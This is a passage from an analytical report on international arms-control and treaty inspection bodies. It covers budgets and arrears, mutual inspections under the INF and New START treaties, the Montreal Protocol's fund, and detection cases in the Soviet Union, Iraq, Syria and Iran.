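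These are good arguments for examining budgets closely and for freezing some of them. They support a single rule for every organisation less well, because a body with more nuclear material to check each year has different needs from one whose task has shrunk. Carlson and Tilemann want the Geneva Group to make that distinction. The arguments are even weaker as a defence of late payment. A budget cut lets managers drop their least useful work in advance, whereas missing dues force them to cancel whatever comes next. Schaefer himself told Congress that organisations had grown used to American delays but that "no payment at all is very disruptive".

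### Neglect or opposition

Defenders of the political explanation would reply that governments find money for what they value, so late payment is only a symptom of lost support. *US Won't Pay UN Dues Unless China Cuts Contributions* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the United States set conditions for paying the billions it owed the UN, including further cuts and steps to counter Chinese influence. This is some evidence for their view, because the United States was using its debt to bargain.

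But that dispute was not about inspectors, and Washington's stated policy towards the two large inspectorates was friendly. The Trump administration included the IAEA and the OPCW in its 2026 budget request, and PISM, a Polish institute of international affairs, found the United States consistently favourable to technical organisations such as the IAEA. Even so, the administration limited payments to international organisations in general while it reviewed them. The review was due within 180 days but was still unfinished after more than a year.

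The way the United States pays its dues makes such accidents more likely. It pays 46 organisations from one account, so a cut aimed at some of them can affect them all. In 2025 the Center for Global Development calculated that a proposed cancellation of funds would leave enough to pay about a third of what the United States owed them. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Exclusive-WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* that the World Trade Organization, which does not deal with weapons, planned to cut spending by about 10 per cent in 2026 because the United States and a growing number of other members were late in paying. If governments were withholding money mainly to weaken inspections, the arrears would be more concentrated in the inspectorates.

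Still, EUR 17.6 million is a tiny sum for the US government, and a president who considered the OPCW urgent could have exempted it from the review. Reagan resumed payments to the IAEA soon after his officials concluded that safeguards were critical. In October 2026, by contrast, the United States was reportedly limiting funds for two verification agencies that its own State Department had described as serving national security (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). Washington most likely approves of these bodies but gives them low priority. China's reasons for paying late are less clear.

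Neglect can do nearly as much damage to a treaty body as opposition, and the extent of the damage depends on the body's financial rules. With a reserve of EUR 20 million, the OPCW could have covered its 2026 shortfall without a pause. But doing so would have emptied the reserve, and if the United States failed to pay its dues again in 2027, the organisation would still have to cut its work or persuade other governments to pay more.

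## The view that a small secretariat can be enough

A treaty can manage with few staff, or none, when others do the work or there is little to do, though the explanations so far all treat a small treaty body as a sign that something went wrong. Its members may inspect one another, a separate fund may pay for compliance, or so few governments may want to break the rules that little policing is needed. On this view, the size of a secretariat is a poor guide to how well a treaty works, and the BWC may need fewer staff than its critics suppose.

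### Rivals that inspect each other

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had no secretariat. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. The inspectors worked for the two governments. The only joint institution was a commission where diplomats settled practical questions. It met 26 times in 13 years, according to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

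The two sides declared 164 sites, 133 of them Soviet. In the opening round, American teams made 114 inspections and Soviet teams made 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors then watched the other side destroy its missiles and checked that it had closed its bases. Each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. Over 13 years the Americans carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

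Each government could also keep up to 30 inspectors at a missile plant on the other's territory. According to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the Americans chose Votkinsk, in the Urals, because its factory had made the banned SS-20 and was then making the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like it. Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Magna, Utah.

Both governments used satellites for much of the remaining monitoring. They promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", the diplomatic term for spy satellites and other remote sensors, and agreed to open the roofs of some missile shelters so that satellites could photograph the inside.

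The New START treaty of 2010 applied similar methods to long-range nuclear weapons and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads on a missile, so when inspectors visited a missile or submarine base, the hosts told them how many each missile carried. Any false declaration risked exposure, because the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design.

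Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Together they had made 328 when the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021). That is almost exactly what the quotas allowed over nine years, so neither government had lost interest.

These inspections were expensive, but national governments paid for them. The United States created an On-Site Inspection Agency for the INF Treaty. In the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency sent 129 teams to watch the Soviet Union destroy missiles and assigned another 64 to escort Soviet inspectors watching the United States destroy its own. A table of treaty bodies would list the INF Treaty with no staff and no budget, although its inspections were among the most intrusive of the Cold War.

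### Why the method suits two countries better than many

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. A treaty with many members usually needs a single inspectorate because, as with the IAEA, mutual checks would run into the thousands.

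Most countries also lack the means to check on the others. The database contains ten promises not to interfere with satellites, all from treaties between two governments that had satellites to protect. A country without satellites would have to rely on what a friendlier or richer country chose to share.

The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe is a partial exception. Its members, eventually about 30 of them, inspected one another's tanks and aircraft without an international inspectorate. But they had negotiated as two military blocs, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, so the arrangement was closer to a two-party one than the number of members suggests.

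### What ended with the two nuclear treaties

Inspections between rivals last only as long as both sides want them. The INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, the United States complained from at least 2013 that Russia was breaking the treaty, and withdrew in 2019. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. There was no neutral inspectorate to examine either side's claims, though inspections of the old sites might have missed a new missile anyway.

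New START failed more gradually. When the United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, Russia refused. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The United States then withheld its own data.

The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not go far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it slightly, and US officials could no longer be sure whether it had. Satellites and other remote methods could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one. The department conceded that even inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty.

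New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Twelve days later, according to RFE/RL's *New START*, a senior American official denied that the United States and Russia had informally agreed to keep to its limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates that their deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, but describes such a maximum build-up as highly unlikely.

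A large secretariat would probably not have saved New START, since no international official could have made Russia admit American inspectors during the war in Ukraine. It might still have preserved a trained staff, shared records and a place to meet. The treaty's commission, which was supposed to meet twice a year, stopped meeting when Russia stayed away.

A co-author of *The Aftermath* has proposed a substitute that needs no inspectors, in which each country would help the other count its missile launchers and bombers by satellite. This may be the best option while relations are so poor. But counting launchers does not reveal how many warheads are on the missiles, which is the information the Americans lost.

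### A small office with a large fund

Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to its Ozone Secretariat. The secretariat has 17 posts, some of which serve a related treaty. Until 2025 one official did most of its scientific work, according to its *Proposed budgets for 2026 and 2027 of the Trust Fund* (2025). The members approved a budget of USD 5.77 million for 2027, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is almost 5 per cent less than the 2025 budget.

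Most of the money goes through the Multilateral Fund, which has covered the extra cost of complying for developing countries since 1991. It has a separate office in Montreal, where 29 people review proposals and monitor spending. UN agencies and the World Bank help countries carry out the projects, which include replacing factory equipment and training technicians.

In November 2026 the members agreed on USD 695 million for 2027–2029, of which USD 360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. This is about USD 230 million a year, or forty times the secretariat's budget. The three-year total is well below the USD 965 million for 2024–2026 and the USD 1.23–1.69 billion that the treaty's expert panel thought necessary, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Australia and the United States had argued that the previous round far exceeded what developing countries needed,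 according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The large unspent balance partly supports their argument, although slow projects can also leave money unspent.

The Protocol also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not accepted its rules, so a country that refuses to join loses suppliers and customers. Members license their imports and exports, so customs officers do much of the work that inspectors might otherwise do. In November 2025 the members suspended a country's trading rights for the first time, ending legal trade with North Korea in HCFCs, a group of refrigerants that damage the ozone layer.

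The members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment", without negotiating a new treaty. An adjustment binds every member automatically, including any that voted against it. Under the Protocol, the members must seek consensus first. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones.

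Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol's list takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 members amended the protocol to add HFCs, which had replaced the older refrigerants. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate. By July 2026, 173 members had ratified that amendment, compared with 197 for each of the earlier ones.

As of July 2026, the ozone treaty's members had never held a vote. That month, the head of the secretariat expressed hope that a dispute over a committee's membership would not lead to the first one, and the members settled it by agreement that week. BWC members also work by consensus, but they cannot outvote an objector. The possibility of a vote probably makes ozone delegates more willing to compromise, even if they never hold one.

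The arrangement is weaker when reports are wrong. Scientists check members' figures by measuring the air, and they find more HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product, than national reports account for. In November 2026 the members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on further measures against illegal trade. The secretariat has no inspectors to send, so a discrepancy can remain unexplained for years.

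The ozone treaty also regulated chemicals that were unusually easy to control. Fairly few companies made the original chemicals, and the largest could profit by selling substitutes. The gases also mix into the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them without entering anyone's territory, whereas a secret weapons laboratory usually leaves no comparable trace.

### A ban without police

Biological weapons are a harder test of this view, because the BWC has no inspectors, no large fund and no trade penalties. Yet these weapons have not spread as widely as many experts feared. In CBW Events in August 2026, Guthrie described this as an underlying success in which the convention had "a major part".

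A ban can influence governments even if nobody enforces it. Once almost every country has renounced a weapon, officials who want one have to hide the budget, the factories and the staff, which makes the programme more expensive. They also cannot openly train soldiers to use the weapon or threaten an enemy with it, which removes much of its military value. A secret programme is still possible, as the Soviet Union proved.

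It is hard to know how much credit the convention deserves, however, because many governments may never have wanted biological weapons, with or without a treaty. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons unreliable before the convention existed.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a general argument of this kind in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that states keep most of their agreements with little enforcement. The Chayeses thought violations usually came from unclear rules or a lack of means, and that help and discussion worked better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that governments mostly sign agreements that require little of them. They argued that the more a treaty changes a state's behaviour, which they called its "depth", the stronger its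 enforcement needs to be, because members have more reason to cheat.

A government that would build 100 missiles without a treaty has little to gain by breaking a limit of 95, so it will probably comply even if nobody checks. A limit of 20 would give it a much stronger motive to cheat, and its rivals would want inspectors and some way to punish cheating. Full compliance with the limit of 95 is therefore almost no evidence that the government would comply with a limit of 20 without inspectors.

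The treaties in this section mostly fit the argument. The INF Treaty required two governments to destroy missiles they had only recently deployed, and they insisted on hundreds of inspections. The Montreal Protocol required large changes in industry and came with payments and trade penalties. The BWC required little of the United States, which had already given up its weapons, but a great deal of the Soviet Union, which violated it. The Montreal Protocol also supports the Chayeses' view, since much of its success came from helping countries that could not afford to comply.

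This argument is hard to test because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. New START may provide some evidence. If the American and Russian arsenals hardly change over the next few years, its limits probably required little restraint by the end, whereas rapid growth would suggest that the treaty was holding them back.

An undemanding treaty can also become important later. A government that gave up biological weapons because they were unreliable may reconsider if scientists make them more precise or easier to produce. The ban would then restrain it for the first time, but the lack of inspectors would matter more. Guthrie says science has fundamentally changed the threat and the need for additional measures "is clear".

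### When few staff are enough

Two rivals can do without a large treaty body if each has satellites, trained inspectors and something the other wants to inspect, and if they stay on good enough terms to let each other's inspectors in. A treaty with many members can work with a small office if outsiders can measure violations from a distance, affordable substitutes exist for what the treaty restricts, and members that break the rules lose money or trade. Somebody still has to pay for the satellites, projects and customs checks, so a small secretariat does not necessarily make a treaty cheap.

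A treaty that meets neither set of conditions can still succeed with a small body if its members have little desire to cheat. The BWC is in this position. Its four staff may be enough while hardly any government wants biological weapons, but they have no way to find out if a government changes its mind.

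## Whether better-funded bodies catch more violations

Underfunding matters much less if extra money buys little detection. The BWC's four staff could not discover a secret weapons programme, but four hundred might not either. The five explanations of why treaty bodies differ lead to different predictions about what money would change. People who blame frozen budgets and late dues expect a better-funded body to catch more violations. On the technical view, money helps inspectors find uranium far more than it would help them find microbes. Lawyers who blame the founding treaty expect money to help little until inspectors have the right to enter. If powerful states decide how strong a body is, detection matters only when those states act on it. Defenders of small secretariats can point out that spies and defectors often discover a programme first.

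Limits in three areas can stop a treaty body from exposing and ending a violation. Legal access is what the treaty entitles inspectors to see. Resources and analysis are the staff, laboratories and information inspectors need to recognise a violation. Enforcement is what other states do when a government lies to inspectors or shuts out people it has agreed to admit. The limit that mattered most in a given case is the one whose removal would have changed the result.

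| | Soviet Union (biological) | Iraq before 1991 (nuclear) | Syria (chemical) | Iran (nuclear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the state hid | A programme with tens of thousands of staff | Several secret ways of enriching uranium | Weapons and sites missing from its 2013 declaration | Early enrichment work; since June 2025, the fate of its enriched uranium |
| What the body could see | No body existed | Declared material at declared sites | Declared sites, and in law any site that a member named | Declared sites, and much more under the 2015 deal |
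| What it could afford | Nothing | About 200 inspectors worldwide | A special team, largely on donations | Very frequent visits and its own laboratories |
| Who found the violation | Defectors | A defector, then inspectors with new powers | Inspectors noticed gaps; a new government opened the sites | Exiles, spies and inspectors |
| What followed | An admission in 1992 | Inspectors dismantled the programme | Loss of voting rights, then destruction after 2024 | Sanctions, a deal and later air strikes |
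| Main limit | Legal access | Legal access and information | Enforcement, then resources | Enforcement |

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

After joining the BWC, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make vaccines and drugs for civilians.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city closed to foreigners. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory there and asked for an explanation in March 1980. The Biological Weapons Convention only required the two governments to consult, and the Soviet Union repeated its explanation. It could also have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council.

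Outsiders argued about the question for 13 years, until Russia admitted a small team under Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 and 1993 the team interviewed families, read gravestones and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in the direction the wind blew that day, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. This work was not expensive, and a few researchers were able to settle the question once they had access.

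The Sverdlovsk accident happened at a single site, and Western governments learned the size of the whole programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four institutes in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up and kept some areas closed, but the experts still left more suspicious than they had arrived. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States that year and described the programme in detail. Russia agreed to further visits but never opened its military laboratories.

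The main obstacle to detecting the Soviet biological weapons programme was legal access. There was no treaty body to fund, and such a body would have had no right of entry. Money alone would have done little. American intelligence agencies spent billions of dollars a year, though not much of it on biology, and still badly underestimated the programme until Pasechnik described it. It is harder to say whether inspectors with a right of entry would have found it. The 1991 visits suggest that they would have seen enough to worry them, but perhaps not enough to convince a government that preferred to believe the denials.

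### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards, and inspectors came about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel of its research reactors. Their job was to confirm that the declared material was still there, and they found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending billions of dollars on secret ways to enrich uranium, and did some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings it had not declared.

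In theory the IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no information to justify one in Iraq. It assigned its inspectors largely according to how much nuclear material each country declared, so they spent a large share of their time in Canada, West Germany and Japan. If members had doubled the safeguards budget in 1985, most of the extra money would have paid for more visits to countries like these.

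National intelligence agencies, with far more money, did little better. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991. Inspectors later found more than twenty.

The ceasefire terms obliged Iraq to admit inspectors anywhere. An Iraqi defector told the Americans about the enrichment work, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying away the equipment while guards fired over their heads. Within months the inspectors had uncovered most of the programme. The IAEA found it because it could now inspect any site and governments had begun to give it intelligence, not because its budget had suddenly grown. Its members later widened its powers in other countries too.

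Even the old inspections may have had some deterrent effect. Iraq had reactor fuel suitable for a bomb, but for most of a decade it left the fuel alone and took slower, costlier routes. It began a crash plan to use the fuel only after invading Kuwait in August 1990. Inspectors would have noticed at their next visit that the fuel was missing, which is probably part of why Iraq had waited.

### Syria before and after Assad

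Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and all the declared chemicals removed from the country. But its staff soon found inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. They have listed 26 issues since 2014, and 19 were still unresolved in May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Some involved large quantities of chemical agents.

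So the inspectors had detected the deception within about a year, but had not proved what Syria still had. Members' 2013 decision let inspectors visit any site that a member linked to the programme, but a right of entry is of limited use against a government that hides evidence during a civil war. Chemical attacks continued, including one with sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did neither, and the following year members suspended its voting rights, which did not change its behaviour. Syria's ally Russia could veto anything stronger in the Security Council.

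The Assad government fell in December 2024, and its successors invited the inspectors back. The OPCW now had information about more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared munitions. They included rockets of the type that had hit Ghouta and, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, aerial bombs like those dropped on Khan Shaykhun. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said access and documents from the new government had made the discovery possible, UN News reported.

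The OPCW's work in Syria before and after Assad fell is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the four cases. The organisation had a broadly similar budget and much the same expertise in both periods, but the government in Damascus had changed. In the decade before Assad fell, the main limit had been enforcement.

Resources mattered more once Syria was cooperating. In October 2025 the then Director-General, Fernando Arias, told members that the teams needed mine-clearance experts, vehicles, security and equipment for destroying weapons. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) records his complaint that, seven months after Syria appealed for help, "not enough has happened". By May 2026 inspectors had visited just over 20 of the additional locations in about 14 months. At that pace, visiting the other 80 or so would take more than four years.

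Evidence can also disappear while inspectors wait for access. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the Assad era told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors had to wait until the area was safe, and when they arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)). More money might have bought better protection and an earlier visit, but it could not have made the country safe. In March 2026, the team had to leave Syria for several weeks because of the war between Iran, Israel and the United States.

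In June Syria declared more production facilities and storage sites, and in August the OPCW watched it destroy 42 aerial bombs, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. OPCW members had restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, 2026, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). The full extent of the old programme may never be known. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW does not expect a completely accurate declaration, partly because Israel has bombed some of the sites (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

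### Iran's loss of inspections

Iran is the best case for spending money on inspectors, but it also shows most clearly how little money can do when a host country shuts them out. Outsiders, rather than inspectors, first exposed Iran's secret enrichment plants. An exile group revealed the one at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed a second, under a mountain at Fordow, in 2009.

But the IAEA's own inspectors then found things that Iran had not admitted. In 2003 they asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran made the inspectors wait for months while it refurbished the building, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In January 2023, on an unannounced visit to the Fordow enrichment plant, inspectors noticed that Iran had not connected its centrifuges in the way it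 had declared. Samples contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, close to weapons grade. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation.

This kind of monitoring is cheap by military standards. In 2015, the IAEA estimated that its extra work under the new nuclear deal with Iran would cost about EUR 9 million a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional monitoring, although it remained bound by its ordinary safeguards agreement. The additional monitoring did not end because of a lack of money.

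On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

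Before the bombing, the IAEA had a close estimate of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. It has been unable to verify the stock, about 440 kilograms, since then. By the agency's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board in June that the agency had stopped all verification work in Iran that February (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors returned in early June, but only to the Bushehr power plant. Bushehr was still the only site they had visited in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

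In a joint statement at that meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that inspectors had long been ready to return and faced no technical obstacle (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador replied that holding his country responsible would reverse cause and effect and blame the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran says it will resume full safeguards under the right conditions but cannot discuss monitoring under threat of attack.

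Iran has an obvious interest in hiding its uranium, but its objection also has some merit. An inspector who confirms where the surviving material is could also help an attacker find it, the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. That danger does not release Iran from its safeguards agreement.

The IAEA was short of cash in 2026, but this was not what kept inspectors out of the bombed sites in Iran. The problem was enforcement, in the unusual sense that other states attacked Iran with great force and left the inspectors knowing less than before.

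### Why known violations are a biased sample

These four cases are famous because somebody eventually exposed the violation. The comparison leaves out any government that cheated without being caught. It also leaves out any government that decided against cheating because it thought inspectors would catch it, since such decisions rarely leave a public record.

The number of violations a body catches can be a misleading measure of how well it works. Suppose ten governments cheat under a weak inspectorate that catches one in five of them. It catches two and misses eight. A better-funded inspectorate catches three in five, and because of that higher risk only two governments cheat. On average, it catches 1.2 and misses 0.8. The better-funded inspectorate catches fewer cheats even though it deters most governments from cheating and catches a larger share of those that do. The same problem applies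 to any comparison of budgets with violations found.

Violations also affect budgets. Governments gave the IAEA more to do after Iraq's violations, so a scandal can make an inspectorate grow as well as result from its weakness. The famous cases probably also make inspectors look worse than they are, because problems they find early tend to be resolved with little publicity. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. It did so while preparing the fuller declarations it had recently agreed to give the IAEA, and few people outside the field remember the case.

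Inspectors have also been right when they found nothing, as in Iraq before the 2003 invasion. A body that can show a government is innocent may prevent a war, but a count of violations does not measure this benefit.

### What more money can buy

Funding increases detection most when inspectors already have access. It pays for laboratories that can find a few particles of uranium in a refurbished building, satellite images, and staff to read the more than 60,000 pages that Syria has handed over. In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of North Korean plutonium showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. An agency that couldn't afford such laboratories might have accepted the declaration.

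Funding can also keep a team together until access improves. For a decade the OPCW's Syria specialists had little success in resolving the open issues, and a finance ministry could reasonably have questioned the need for them. But when the new government let them in, they already knew which claims were doubtful. If the OPCW had dismissed them, it would have needed years to rebuild that knowledge.

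More money would not give a treaty body the authority to start an investigation. The OPCW has received allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, but Director-General Arias told members in March 2026 that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" there. In February, five European governments announced that their own investigations had found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with the toxin epibatidine. Arias could confirm that such a use would count as a chemical weapon, but had to leave the matter to the members. A larger budget also would not persuade Iran to open its bombed sites or Russia to give up its veto.

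Underfunding therefore does the most harm to the OPCW and the IAEA, which have rights they could use more fully. For the BWC's support unit, more money without new powers would improve reporting and help governments prepare, but would probably catch very few cheats. This supports the lawyers' explanation for the missing inspectors more than the budgetary one. The political view also has support, because inspectors' legal rights did not protect them in Syria or Iran when powerful states disagreed.

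Blind trials would provide better evidence on detection. A government could hide signs of a mock violation at one of its own plants and have several teams search for them with different amounts of time, staff and equipment. The OPCW already tests its partner laboratories similarly, using prepared samples. Trials at whole sites would measure how much detection improves with each extra euro spent, though a hostile host would be harder to inspect than a cooperative one.

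Deterrence is harder to measure, and the best evidence may come from the records of fallen governments. After Muammar Gaddafi lost power in 2011, Libya's new authorities declared chemical shells that he had concealed from the OPCW. In Iraq, by contrast, the 2003 search supported the inspectors' findings. Records from Assad's government in Syria could reveal much more, including whether officials ever abandoned work because they feared an inspection or simply moved it to another site.

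## Whether a weak body can be strengthened later

Governments that want an international AI body may have to choose between a weak one they can agree on soon and a strong one they may never agree on. Accepting the weak one makes sense if members usually strengthen such bodies later. The lawyers who blame underfunding on founding treaties expect this to happen rarely. Those who favor the political explanation think a body can grow as soon as powerful states need it to. Those who blame the way members pay expect members to grant new powers more readily than new money.

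### The IAEA's new powers after 1991

The discovery that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme embarrassed the IAEA. According to Findlay, Hans Blix, the agency's head at the time, used the inspection system's failure to argue for a better one, and got the changes through before governments that disliked them had regrouped. The agency made some changes at once under its existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at places its inspectors already visited. Others required new rights, so members negotiated a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the Board of Governors approved in May 1997.

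A state that accepts the Protocol declares its uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, relevant research and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories examine for particles of uranium or plutonium. Under these rules, the inspectors who came to Tuwaitha twice a year could have asked to enter the undeclared buildings next door.

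The Board could not impose the Protocol on any state, because each safeguards agreement is a treaty between one state and the agency, and neither can change it alone. A draft Non-Proliferation Treaty document quoted by Hiroshima for Peace describes accepting the Protocol as "the sovereign decision of any State". Once in force, however, the Protocol binds the state. Brazil opposes making it the standard for all states.

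Acceptance has been wide but slow. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a Protocol in force in June 2025. The Board approved Algeria's Protocol in 2004, but Algeria signed it only in 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Iran signed its Protocol in 2003 and has never ratified it. Three quarters is a high share for a voluntary commitment, but states with something to hide have the most reason to stay out.

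Even a small correction can take decades. In 2005 the IAEA's Board tightened an arrangement that spares countries with little nuclear material from most reporting and inspection. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the old version, and the IAEA no longer draws a conclusion about whether those states are keeping their promises.

Changing the agency's founding treaty is harder still. In 1999 members approved an amendment that would let them adopt a budget every two years instead of every year. Two thirds of members must accept it before it takes effect. In July 2023 that meant 119 states, but only 61 had accepted it, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024). Since governments had not completed a change to the budget schedule after 24 years, they are unlikely to grant serious new powers by the same route.

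### The budget rise of 2003 and the commission of 2008

The Additional Protocol gave the agency more to do, but its members did not agree on a substantial budget increase until 2003. They then raised the regular budget by about a tenth in real terms over four years, mostly for safeguards. It was the first large real increase since the mid-1980s. North Korea had just announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors were examining Iran's secret enrichment work. The United States, which usually defended zero growth, pressed for the increase.

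Members also had to settle who would pay. Since 1971, poorer countries had received a discount on their share of safeguards costs. At the 2003 General Conference, members agreed to phase out the discount over seven to 25 years, giving the least developed countries the most time (Mayhew and Kirsten, *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*).

The IAEA has mostly used its wider powers to redirect inspections. For each state, its staff now work out the routes by which the government could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They focus most on short routes and those that use the most sensitive material, and no longer simply on the countries that declare the most. Under the latest version of this method, the number of field visits has stayed the same or fallen in almost every state, which the agency says was consistent with its need to stay within existing resources.

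A more ambitious attempt to raise the budget failed. In 2007 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, appointed a commission of eminent persons, chaired by the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo, to plan the agency's work to 2020. Its May 2008 report urged members to double the regular budget, then a little under EUR 300 million, by 2020. In 2020, according to Mayhew and Kirsten, it was EUR 377.4 million, an increase of a little over a quarter before allowing for inflation. The cost of planned activities without secure funding grew much faster, from EUR 87.6 million in 2018 to EUR 149.5 million in 2023.

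The commission's timing was poor, since the financial crisis reached its height within months. It also had no scandal to cite, only a forecast that nuclear power would expand and the agency's work with it. Such forecasts give finance ministries little reason to act quickly. A powerful supporter was not enough either. President Obama called for more resources for inspections in April 2009, but when ElBaradei asked for about 11 per cent more for 2010, members agreed to roughly half of that. Findlay warns that a secretariat's open bid for a larger role may backfire without a crisis to justify it.

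### The OPCW vote of June 2018

The OPCW's inspectors could establish that chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but they had no mandate to say who had used them. A joint body of the UN and the OPCW took on that task in 2015. The Trench recounts that in November 2017, after the body blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in the Security Council. Four months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and began to gather support for giving the OPCW itself the power to identify who had used chemical weapons.

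Britain and its allies asked for a special session of all the members, which needed the support of a third of them. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that more than 64 agreed. On 27 June 2018 members rejected five amendments and then adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

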